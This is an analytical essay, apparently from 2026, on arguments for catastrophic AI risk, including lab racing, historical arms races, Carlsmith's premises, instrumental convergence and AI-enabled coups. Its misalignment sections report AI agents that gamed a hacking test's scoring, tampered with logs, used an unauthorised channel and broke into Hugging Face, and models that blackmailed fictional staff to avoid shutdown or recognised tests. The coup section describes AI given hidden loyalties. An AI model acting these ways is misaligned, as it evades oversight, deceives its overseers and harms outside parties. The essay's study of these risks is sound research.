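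In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He is openly arguing for racing out of fear, which is hard to separate from racing to win. Chinese leaders could reasonably see an attempt to stay ahead in a plan that slows American companies a little and Chinese companies a lot.

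### The antitrust dispute

Competition law complicates any joint slowdown, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may be acting as a cartel. Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press).

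On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the leaders' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement, which began to take shape with the employees' statement in July, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also accept the companies' right to ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

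Trump rejected the calls for regulation and suggested that strong rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition.

Amodei and Altman can both be right, because they were talking about different measures. A company can test its models, filter their answers and admit outside inspectors on its own. It needs an agreement only for steps it would refuse to take alone, such as limiting how fast its models improve. The antitrust problem therefore matters most to companies that would hold back only if their rivals did too. An insincere leader can also use it as an excuse, by supporting a joint slowdown that he expects the law to forbid. A waiver would remove that excuse, and the companies' actions afterward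 would be much better evidence of their motives than their statements so far.

### Who has paid for safety?

Some companies have accepted burdens that their rivals did not have to bear. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, without waiting for other companies to do the same, and has started working with them. Amodei says that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He has an obvious interest in saying so. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more mixed account, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

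Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. If he is right, rivals copy each other's precautions as well as their shortcuts, and the race argument depends on the assumption that the pressure to cut corners is stronger. Mowshowitz objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages everyone to build superintelligence faster. He also considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in others matching them.

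In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that some other companies had adopted filters that block help with biological weapons, that some had not, and that nothing obliged any company to keep them. Several companies therefore pay for a filter that some competitors do without, which they would not do if rivals raced by default. Amodei worried that companies might later remove filters to save money but did not report that any had, so his account is not evidence that competition has forced any company to drop one.

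In 2026, OpenAI reportedly both dismissed safety concerns and acted on them. Its executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to a *New York Times* investigation described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). In late September, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, the company said it was pausing training for a second time, *Fortune* reported. Altman also postponed OpenAI's public share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

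Executives ignore warnings because of overconfidence or poor management as well as competition, and a company whose agents have just broken out has legal and commercial reasons to pause as well as moral ones. An incident supports the race argument only if there is some sign that the company would have acted differently without rivals, such as an internal memo or a decision it reversed when a competitor slowed down, and none of these incidents includes such a sign.

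On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House accord that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company can break it without legal punishment. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei described the accord as only a start. The companies can keep every promise in it and still develop AI as fast as before, so it does not directly test whether rivals will hold back.

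### Three cases from history

Older rivalries are useful evidence because archives and defectors have since revealed what each side believed. The table describes three in which one side misjudged the other.

| Case | What one side believed | What was true | What it did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945 | Germany might build an atomic bomb first | The German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war | The United States carried on after Germany's surrender in May 1945 and bombed Japan in August |
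| The "missile gap", 1957 to 1967 | The Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s | It had only a handful in 1961 | The United States learned this in 1961 but kept building until it had 1,054 |
| Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992 | Some Soviet officials thought that the United States was still secretly making them | President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 | Russia admitted the Soviet programme in 1992 |

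The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Refugee scientists who knew their German colleagues' abilities urged the American government to act. By the end of 1944, captured documents had shown that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because his reason for joining no longer applied. Almost everyone else stayed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the main laboratory, later testified that his staff had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered.

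The decision to continue does not support the claim that rivals race by default, because by then there was no rival in the race. It does not support the other claim either, since the United States was still fighting Japan and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. It does suggest that fear can start a project which other motives then keep going, so removing the fear may not be enough to stop it. Germany's behaviour is evidence against racing by default, since it was at war with powerful enemies and had excellent physicists, yet never made an all-out attempt to build a bomb.

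After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American politicians and officials warned of a "missile gap" that would leave the country open to attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting about weapons he did not have. This is good evidence that rivals race when afraid, even if the fear is unfounded. But satellite photographs had dispelled the fear by late 1961, and the American missile programme continued for years, which fits that claim less well. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States had ended up with more than it needed because it had insured itself against what the Soviet Union might build. On his account, the government was still afraid, but of a possible future force. Photographs cannot dispel that kind of fear, so acting on it is close in practice to racing by default. The Soviet Union, meanwhile,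 built up its own force and overtook the United States in number of missiles around 1970.

In the third case, Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and an international treaty banned them in 1972. His advisers thought that such weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons and might spread to poorer countries that had none. The decision counts against the claim that rivals race by default. However, the United States had less to fear from a rival's lead in biological weapons because it had another way to deter an attack. A rival's lead in AI would be harder to tolerate if superintelligence could disarm a country's nuclear forces, as some people expect.

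The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If the leaders who ordered the expansion also believed this, their conduct supports the claim about fear. It supports the claim about racing by default if they knew the Americans were complying. The Soviet Union broke the agreement for two decades without drawing the United States back into a race, but the Americans did not know the scale of the programme, so this shows only that undetected cheating need not provoke a response.

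### Races that never began

Three famous cases cannot show how often rivals race. Historians write about arms races because these races produce weapons, budgets and crises. A government that considers a dangerous technology and then drops the idea may leave no public record.

Suppose 100 pairs of rivals could each have raced to build some dangerous technology, and 20 did. If historians described 18 of those races but only six of the 80 cases without a race, a reader would find 24 cases, three quarters of them races, even though only a fifth of the pairs raced. This uneven record weakens the claim that rivals race by default, because that claim is about how common races are. It weakens the claim that rivals race when afraid much less, because researchers can test that claim by starting from cases in which governments were frightened and looking at what they did.

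Any comparison of how governments behave under competition must include frightened governments that held back, and those cases are easy to overlook. A fair test would start with a list of technologies that were feasible and tempting, chosen without regard to what happened next, and then count how many led to a race. Secrecy can cause the opposite error by making governments appear to have held back when they had not. Until Russia acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons program in 1992, a historian could have listed biological weapons as a case in which both superpowers had held back.

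## Misalignment arguments: which human choices they need

A race can push developers into using AI systems they do not know how to control. If such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims nobody intended, it could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted. The misalignment argument therefore does not require anyone to be malicious, but people still have to build the system, use it and fail to stop it.

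### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated how likely each is if the ones before it are true. The table separates what each premise assumes about people from what it assumes about AI.

| Premise | Estimate in 2021 | Assumption about people | Assumption about AI |
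|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | Somebody keeps paying for the research | Such systems are possible |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | People want the work these systems could do | Simpler systems could not do it as well |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | Flawed systems can tempt or fool decision-makers | Its aims are hard to control |
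| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Somebody uses them, despite earlier warnings | The flaws lead to harmful actions |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | Attempts to correct the problem fail | The systems can overcome resistance |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None | The systems would not create a good future themselves |

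Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for the premises gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He called the numbers unstable, and his low and high estimates gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

The premise about incentives assumes very little about motives. In Carlsmith's example, if people will buy tables and flammable ones are the most efficient to make, there is an incentive to make flammable tables even if buyers would prefer fireproof ones. His doubts about this premise are mainly technical, since collections of specialised systems might do the same work without making plans or understanding power.

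The premise about use requires only that someone use a misaligned system. Carlsmith worries about systems that are useful and behave well in tests, because many developers of varying caution will want to use them. The least cautious can use them first, which puts competitive pressure on the rest. He does not expect people to deliberately use a system that is obviously useless and dangerous.

The assumption about correction is harder to classify. If a laboratory notices its AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, the staff can shut it down. As long as any one of several people could stop the system, the argument holds only if all of them fail to, which is a strong assumption. If the system has copied itself onto computers around the world, stopping it may take cooperation from every country, and the argument then requires only that one country refuse.

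Carlsmith thinks early failures would alert people but might not save them. Developers who punish a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems may also show fewer warning signs, because they can better predict what people will notice. He compares the problem to climate change, which scientists agreed on in the 1980s and governments have still not solved. But he notes that people have refrained from cloning humans, and that accidents led some countries to build less nuclear power.

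Even if humanity were certain to use dangerous systems and fail to correct them, the risk would be only about 20% based on Carlsmith's other 2021 estimates. Most of the remaining doubt is about technology. AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks are now common, so a reader today might treat the first two premises in the table as settled. Doing so while keeping his other original estimates would raise his overall risk estimate from 5% to about 10%.

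### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assume even less about people. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts the outcome in its title for superintelligence built with anything like current methods. They expect this whether the builder is a greedy company, a frightened government or a charity trying to cure cancer, because they think nobody knows how to give such a system the aims they want it to have.

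Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that the death of everyone on Earth was "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote chance. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes the passage in *Instrumental Divergence*.

The book's title claims that no matter who builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. A single safe superintelligence built with current methods would refute this, so the claim requires very strong assumptions about technology, including that training will reliably produce deadly aims and that no defence will work. Predicting that everyone will actually die also requires assuming that somebody will build a superintelligence. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of building one in the next decade, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them would succeed.

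A pessimist who is less confident that any one superintelligence would be deadly could rely on the number of builders instead. Suppose that five developers each build a superintelligence, and each system has a 20% chance of destroying humanity. The chance of disaster is 67% if the risks are independent, but it remains 20% if the developers use such similar methods that all five systems are safe or all are deadly.

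### Routes to safety

If anyone who builds would cause a catastrophe, safety requires that nobody build. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines this kind of requirement. It starts with an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and describes four ways that argument could turn out to be wrong.

| Survival story | How humanity survives | What people have to do |
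|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough | Nothing |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Everyone able to break the ban must keep it |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have no aims that lead them to destroy humanity | Developers must keep building systems with harmless aims |
| Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems | The people in charge must almost never fail |

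A ban is difficult because the whole world would have to agree to it, even though each country and company could gain by continuing development. It would also have to last. Suppose ten governments could each build a dangerous system in secret, and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The ban would then have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years, but only about a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. Monitoring the specialised chips used to train large models could help by reducing the number of governments able to cheat, even if none became more trustworthy.

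Cappelen and colleagues think accidents might persuade people to accept a ban. They quote Amodei as saying in 2024 that "we don't have clear and present danger", only a line on a graph. By September 2026 an attack by AI agents had helped persuade him to call for slower progress, though not for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues also conclude that safety work could, by preventing a small accident, remove the warning that would have led to a ban.

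Alignment and oversight also depend on the choices people continue to make. If a harmless superintelligence left Earth to explore space, companies would probably try to build another that stayed and did useful things. If oversight made today's systems safe, developers would be tempted to build more powerful ones that the same methods might not control.

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding when the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. An optimist who puts the risk below 1% must give each story a chance of at least about 68%, or be especially confident in one of them.

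These estimates cover a few thousand years, which makes survival look harder than it would over a few decades. A temporary ban could be enough if researchers used the time to solve the alignment problem. Such a ban would require far less of people in general than a permanent ban, but more of researchers.

### From human motives to machine motives

The misuse argument depends on somebody being willing to cause mass death. The misalignment argument depends instead on a strong assumption about an AI system's motives, namely that its aims lead it to accept the death or permanent disempowerment of humanity.

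AI systems can develop unintended aims because developers reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment, a simulated agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful.

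In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses both examples but points out that a misaligned system need not be dangerous. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. Many writers rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom developed, to argue that unintended aims would lead to catastrophe. According to this thesis, some things, such as survival, resources and power, would help an agent achieve almost any aim, so intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a system whose only aim is to calculate the digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and would calculate no more if people switched it off.

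Thorstad objects that the usefulness of power to an agent is not enough to show that the agent would seek it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The misalignment argument needs what he calls "catastrophic goal pursuit", the claim that many intelligent agents would probably seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. This is much stronger than the claim that power is useful, or even that agents will often seek some of it.

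### When would seizing power be worth it?

A simple model shows what the dispute is about. Suppose an AI system can achieve a share m of its aims by working peacefully. If it tries to seize control of the world, it has a chance s of achieving them completely, and otherwise achieves nothing. Let h be how much it minds the harm to people, where an h of 1 would cancel out everything it gained. Trying to seize control is then the better choice if

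s × (1 − h) > m

A system sent to buy milk might expect to achieve 99% of its aim peacefully. Even if it did not care about people, it should try to seize control only if it were more than 99% sure of success. A system that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might peacefully achieve only 1% of what it could with the whole world's resources. If it did not care about people, a chance of success above 1% would be enough to justify trying to seize control. With an h of 0.9, the threshold would rise to 10%, and with an h of 1 or more, it should never try.

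Gallow objects that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and finds that she would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival or gaining resources, and concludes that the biases he does find only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

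In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler go further and argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This is compatible with Gallow's result, because an agent can be biased towards something that rationality does not require.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. According to the summary of his objection in *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), an action promotes a goal only in comparison with an alternative, and seizing extreme power does not generally promote a goal better than gaining a moderate amount. In the model, this means m is often high. A system might also find specialised ways to achieve its aim that work better than gathering power.

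Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much of something as possible, for which extreme power would be useful. They also think that a system far superior to humans could disempower them with little effort, and that it could pursue its aim directly and gather power at the same time. In response to Gallow, they argue that he mostly analyses single decisions, while dangerous power-seeking would usually involve a series of them.

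Gallow anticipates the reply that takeover would cost the system little. A cost is something an agent does not want, so calling takeover low-cost assumes something about what the agent wants. The reply succeeds only if the system cares little about people, and the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may have limited use for predicting behaviour. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always tell which of its options would give it more power. The idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence that could easily gain such power, and weaker for the less capable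 systems that would come before it.

### Amodei's weaker version

Amodei also rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He thinks this claim relies on the mistaken assumption that a system will be fixed on a single narrow goal. Anthropic's research suggests instead that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the writing used to train them.

He proposes "a more moderate and more robust version" of the argument, in which AI models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, first to individuals and perhaps eventually to humanity. A model might imitate rebellious machines from science fiction, decide that humans deserve to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else.

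This is an existence claim about machines, much like the claim that one person in a million would commit mass murder. It doesn't matter which strange motive a system has, so refuting one story doesn't refute the others. But the argument works only if some strange behaviour is both coherent and destructive. If 5% of strange behaviours were coherent, 2% were destructive and the two properties were unrelated, only one in 1,000 would be both. Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk, but not inevitable or even probable from first principles.

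Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses Amodei of misrepresenting the people he criticises. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky says the same would be true if it wanted a hundred things, and that he used a single goal in his examples because that was easier to explain.

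Yudkowsky is right that adding goals does not make a system safe. In the model above, a hundred goals that have nothing to do with people would leave h at zero. But his reply does not answer Thorstad, whose reason for not robbing a bank is that some of his goals are about other people. A system's safety depends on whether its goals include a concern for people that is strong enough to outweigh the rest.

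Mowshowitz adds that agents guided by virtues or moral rules would also find power useful. He expects the complicated psychology of today's models to disappear as they become more capable, leaving systems that act optimally. This is a much stronger prediction about future AI than Amodei's argument requires.

### Copies are not independent

Companies can run millions of copies of one model, but that number is the wrong value for N in the formula for the chance of at least one harmful act. The formula requires independence, and the copies tend to have the same flaws because they have the same training.

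Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a flaw that appears in one task in a million. If the flaw exists, it will almost certainly appear within ten million tasks, so the chance of seeing it by then is about 10%. Running a hundred times as many tasks would barely change that. The number of separately trained models may matter more, but Amodei notes that companies use similar training methods and that nearly all systems may come from a few base models.

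Shared flaws also weaken the hope that good AI systems will restrain bad ones, because the good systems may fail at the same time. Tests on many copies could reveal a common flaw early, but only if models behave normally during tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognise a test. When its researchers altered a model internally so that it would treat tests as real use, it behaved worse.

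### Harm that nobody intended

In laboratory experiments, AI models have behaved harmfully without any user asking them to. Amodei reports that Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after being told that they would shut it down, and that models from other major developers often did the same. Critics call such experiments artificial because they put the model in a situation that invites bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps. In one experiment in real training environments, Claude cheated after being told not to, seemed to conclude that it was a bad person and then behaved destructively in other ways. Anthropic fixed this by telling the model that cheating in training was allowed.

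In a much larger incident outside the laboratory, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a test of hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, learned during six days at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs.

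About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the attack's purpose as stealing solutions to the test, but METR later concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

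The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can cooperate to do serious harm that no person intended. It also supports the weaker forms of instrumental convergence, since the agents broke into another company's computers to get a better score. It does not establish that AI agents would pursue goals in catastrophic ways, because cheating on a test is very different from trying to take permanent control of humanity.

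But it weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and the model refused on moral grounds. He takes such answers as a sign that language models understand human aims too well to misread instructions so badly. But a model can answer an ethics question correctly and still act badly during a long task.

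The agents did not all behave alike. The version of the report on the forum LessWrong describes an agent that declined to take part and called another agent's actions malicious. But the agents could read one another's messages, so their choices were not independent, and treating them as 1,200 separate decisions would overstate the evidence.

OpenAI chose to run a large group of capable agents on a hacking test, and its barriers failed to contain them. In Carlsmith's argument, dangerous systems do damage after developers deploy them, but these agents did damage during testing. A misalignment argument may therefore need to assume only that somebody runs a dangerous system, even if nobody decides to release it.

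The Decoder reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes and that METR had documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one people get. People discovered and investigated the attack, which is some evidence for Carlsmith's hope that they will correct early failures. It is less certain that they will correct its causes, and a LessWrong reader complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for the investigation.

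### Does a superintelligence add only one actor?

Sotos argues that concerns about superintelligence are secondary at most, because people can already cause the same disasters. In his model, if 3,000 people are able to end civilization and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilization's median survival time is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance would shorten that time by 28 days. If there were already 30,000 such people, adding it would shorten the median by less than seven hours.

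The arithmetic is correct, but the result comes from assuming that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance per year of ending civilization, which he calculates is equivalent to 50,000 more people able to end it. Adding these to the original 3,000 would cut the median survival time from 231 years to about 13.

He replies that 50,000 people with this ability are more likely than murderous software and will appear sooner. If there are already 180,000 of them, as he suggests there might be, the same superintelligence would cut the median only from 3.8 years to 3.0. His conclusion therefore depends on the very strong assumption that huge numbers of people can already end civilization. If a lack of skill still stops nearly all of them, AI can add much more danger.

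A large rise in early risk can also barely change the median. Suppose a new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being hostile, in which case it has a 50% chance each year of ending civilization, and is otherwise harmless. Adding this risk to the risk from 3,000 able people would lower the median only from 231 years to about 196, but it would raise the chance of collapse within the first decade from 3% to 13%.

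Counting a superintelligence as one actor also leaves out its possible effects on the other actors. It could teach more people to make weapons, which would raise N, or help defenders, which would lower each person's chance of success. It could also invent weapons that no human knows how to make. Sotos acknowledges this possibility but thinks a superintelligence would not need new weapons if people had left existing ones unguarded.

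His practical advice to secure laboratories, weapons and power grids is still sound despite these objections. Securing them would limit what a malicious person or a misaligned AI system could do. He points out that Stalin could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services, and could not have done so from Switzerland. Even a superintelligence might need materials or equipment that take time to obtain, which would give people a chance to stop it.

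### Is the danger really in people?

The philosopher Michael Huemer also attributes the danger to people rather than to AI. If he means only that AI systems cannot do harm until people build them, he is right, but this does not count against the misalignment argument, which already includes that step. Like the claim that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, it would be true of almost any technology.

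The Hugging Face attack is a clear counterexample to the view that AI is dangerous only when somebody wants to do harm. A more defensible view is that malicious people are the greater danger. Whether they are depends on how many of them can cause a catastrophe and how often they would try, compared with how likely AI systems are to acquire deadly aims and succeed in acting on them. Evidence about human violence can help with only the human side of this comparison.

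Solving alignment could also make human motives matter more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a misaligned superhuman system might take control from humanity, while an aligned one would obey people who might want to take control themselves. They think many current alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse easier, because people who want to misuse a system need it to follow their instructions. They do not think this tradeoff is inevitable, and they recommend better governance and methods for restricting what AI systems can do.

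They add that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power such a system would give. This claim about all humans is stronger than their argument needs. The argument would work if at least one of the people likely to control an obedient superintelligence would abuse it.

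## Seizure of power by a small group

Only a few people are likely to control the most capable AI systems. They might include the heads of a handful of companies, the leaders of one or two countries, and some of their generals and officials. The argument that one of them could use AI to dominate everyone else therefore requires much stronger assumptions about each person than the argument about lone attackers, which can rely on the large number of potential attackers.

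### What small numbers require

If each of N people has a yearly chance p of acting, the chance that at least one of them acts in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Solving for p gives the yearly chance each person would need for the group to pose a given risk. The table assumes that their choices are independent.

| People able to seize power | p for a 50% chance that at least one acts in a year | p for a 10% chance |
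|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 7 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 7% | 1% |
| 3 | 21% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |

Almost anyone can accept a p of 7 in 10 million, but a p of 7% is a serious accusation against ten particular people. The argument is easier to defend over a longer period because it needs a smaller p. If ten people hold this power for ten years, a p of 0.7% is enough for a 50% chance, provided that p is the chance that each person acts in any given year, rather than a fixed share of people who are willing to act.

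Extra people can also reduce this danger, because others with similar AI systems may be able to stop a would-be ruler. Suppose only one person has advanced AI, and each year there is a 1% chance that they try to seize power, which would be certain to succeed. The risk over ten years is about 10%. If ten people have equally good systems and are each as likely to try, but the others defeat nine attempts in ten, the risk is still about 10%. Sharing access reduces the risk only if it cuts each attempt's chance of success by a larger factor than it increases the number of people who might try.

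### Power from an obedient machine

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that an aligned superhuman system would obey people who want to take control. Their argument builds on the work of the philosopher Simon Friederich, who writes that people with a monopoly on such a system may have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". These people could take control secretly or manipulate the public into accepting them as leaders.

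Someone who thinks a misaligned AI system could take over the world has little reason to doubt that an obedient one could do so for its owner. The dispute is then about whether the owner would want it to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite Carlsmith's view that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it securely, though this is a judgement about human nature rather than a measured result. If "many" meant one person in five, the chance that at least one of ten people with that opportunity took it would be 89%.

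The definition of alignment does not specify whom a system serves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that a system aligned with everybody would have no outsiders to harm. But in practice, anyone able to retrain the system could change whom it serves, and a government could force its designers to do so.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not enough to establish a catastrophe. The argument also needs an explanation of how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

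### Doing without accomplices

A dictator needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check by replacing these people with machines loyal to one person. It considers systems far more capable than those of April 2025, which could outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and could control robots capable of replacing soldiers.

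Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs the help of 20 officers, each with an independent 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do so is only about 1%. If AI reduces the number needed to two, the chance rises to 64%. Real officers do not decide independently, since many will join a coup they think is bound to succeed. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, and Forethought suggests that AI could also help with this, for instance by giving every commander the same false advice.

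A head of state could openly demand that military AI systems obey him, and exploit any unclear rule about what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. Once AI systems do most of an AI company's research, the head of the company could secretly order them to give the next generation a hidden loyalty to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors, eventually including military machines that would turn on the government whose army bought them. A small group could also keep the best hacking or weapons-design systems for itself, then take over other people's military robots or build its own. It might not need many robots, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

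South Korea shows how the existing check can work. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal martial law within hours. In Asia Times (2024), the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright report that all 190 members present voted against Yoon, including 18 from his own party. Yoon has since received a life sentence for rebellion, which he is appealing.

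Yoon's attempt to seize power could have gone differently even with human soldiers. GIGA, a German research institute, notes that loyalists in crucial command positions supported him, and thinks a less amateurish attempt might have let him establish an elected dictatorship. Machines that obeyed only him might have kept the lawmakers out.

AI could also make a dictatorship harder to end. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and a government that taxed AI companies instead of citizens would depend less on its people's prosperity. A ruler could even use AI to replace the allies who had helped him to power. Forethought adds that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might let its leaders dominate the rest of the world. That also requires the strong assumption that the country's lead is large enough to defeat every other state.

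### What leaders have done with the power they had

Many leaders try to keep power when the rules require them to give it up. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* traces the strategies of 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried.

Wanting another term is very different from wanting to rule everyone permanently. No one has measured what share of the leaders who tried to stay would also take absolute power if they could. If it were one in five, that would be about 7% of all leaders who reached the end of their terms, and a group of ten such leaders would have a 50% chance of including at least one who would do so. If it were one in 50, the chance would be about 6%.

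Self-coups, in which a sitting leader illegally takes power from other parts of the state, are closer to the case at hand. Chin and Wright count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, more than 80% of which succeeded. If there were about 60 democracies on average, the rate is roughly 1% per leader per year. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts 147 self-coups by national leaders of all kinds from 1950 to 2022, or about 1.3% per leader per year if there were 150 countries on average. If ten people each had a 1% chance per year of attempting to seize power, the chance of at least one attempt in a decade would be 63%.

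This rate probably does not apply to the people who will control advanced AI. Chin and Wright say that self-coups do not typically happen in long-established democracies like the United States, although their list includes Donald Trump's attempt to overturn his 2020 election defeat. There is hardly any record of company executives trying to seize power. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, find that civilians lead few coups. Powell and Thyne's widely used data cover only attempts by the military or other elites "within the state apparatus", so a company's chief executive who overthrew a government from outside it would not count.

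The historical rate could also be too low, because seizing power has been risky. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 unsuccessful attempts between 1945 and early 2026. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether people attempt a coup. If AI made success much more likely, some people who would not have tried at even odds might do so.

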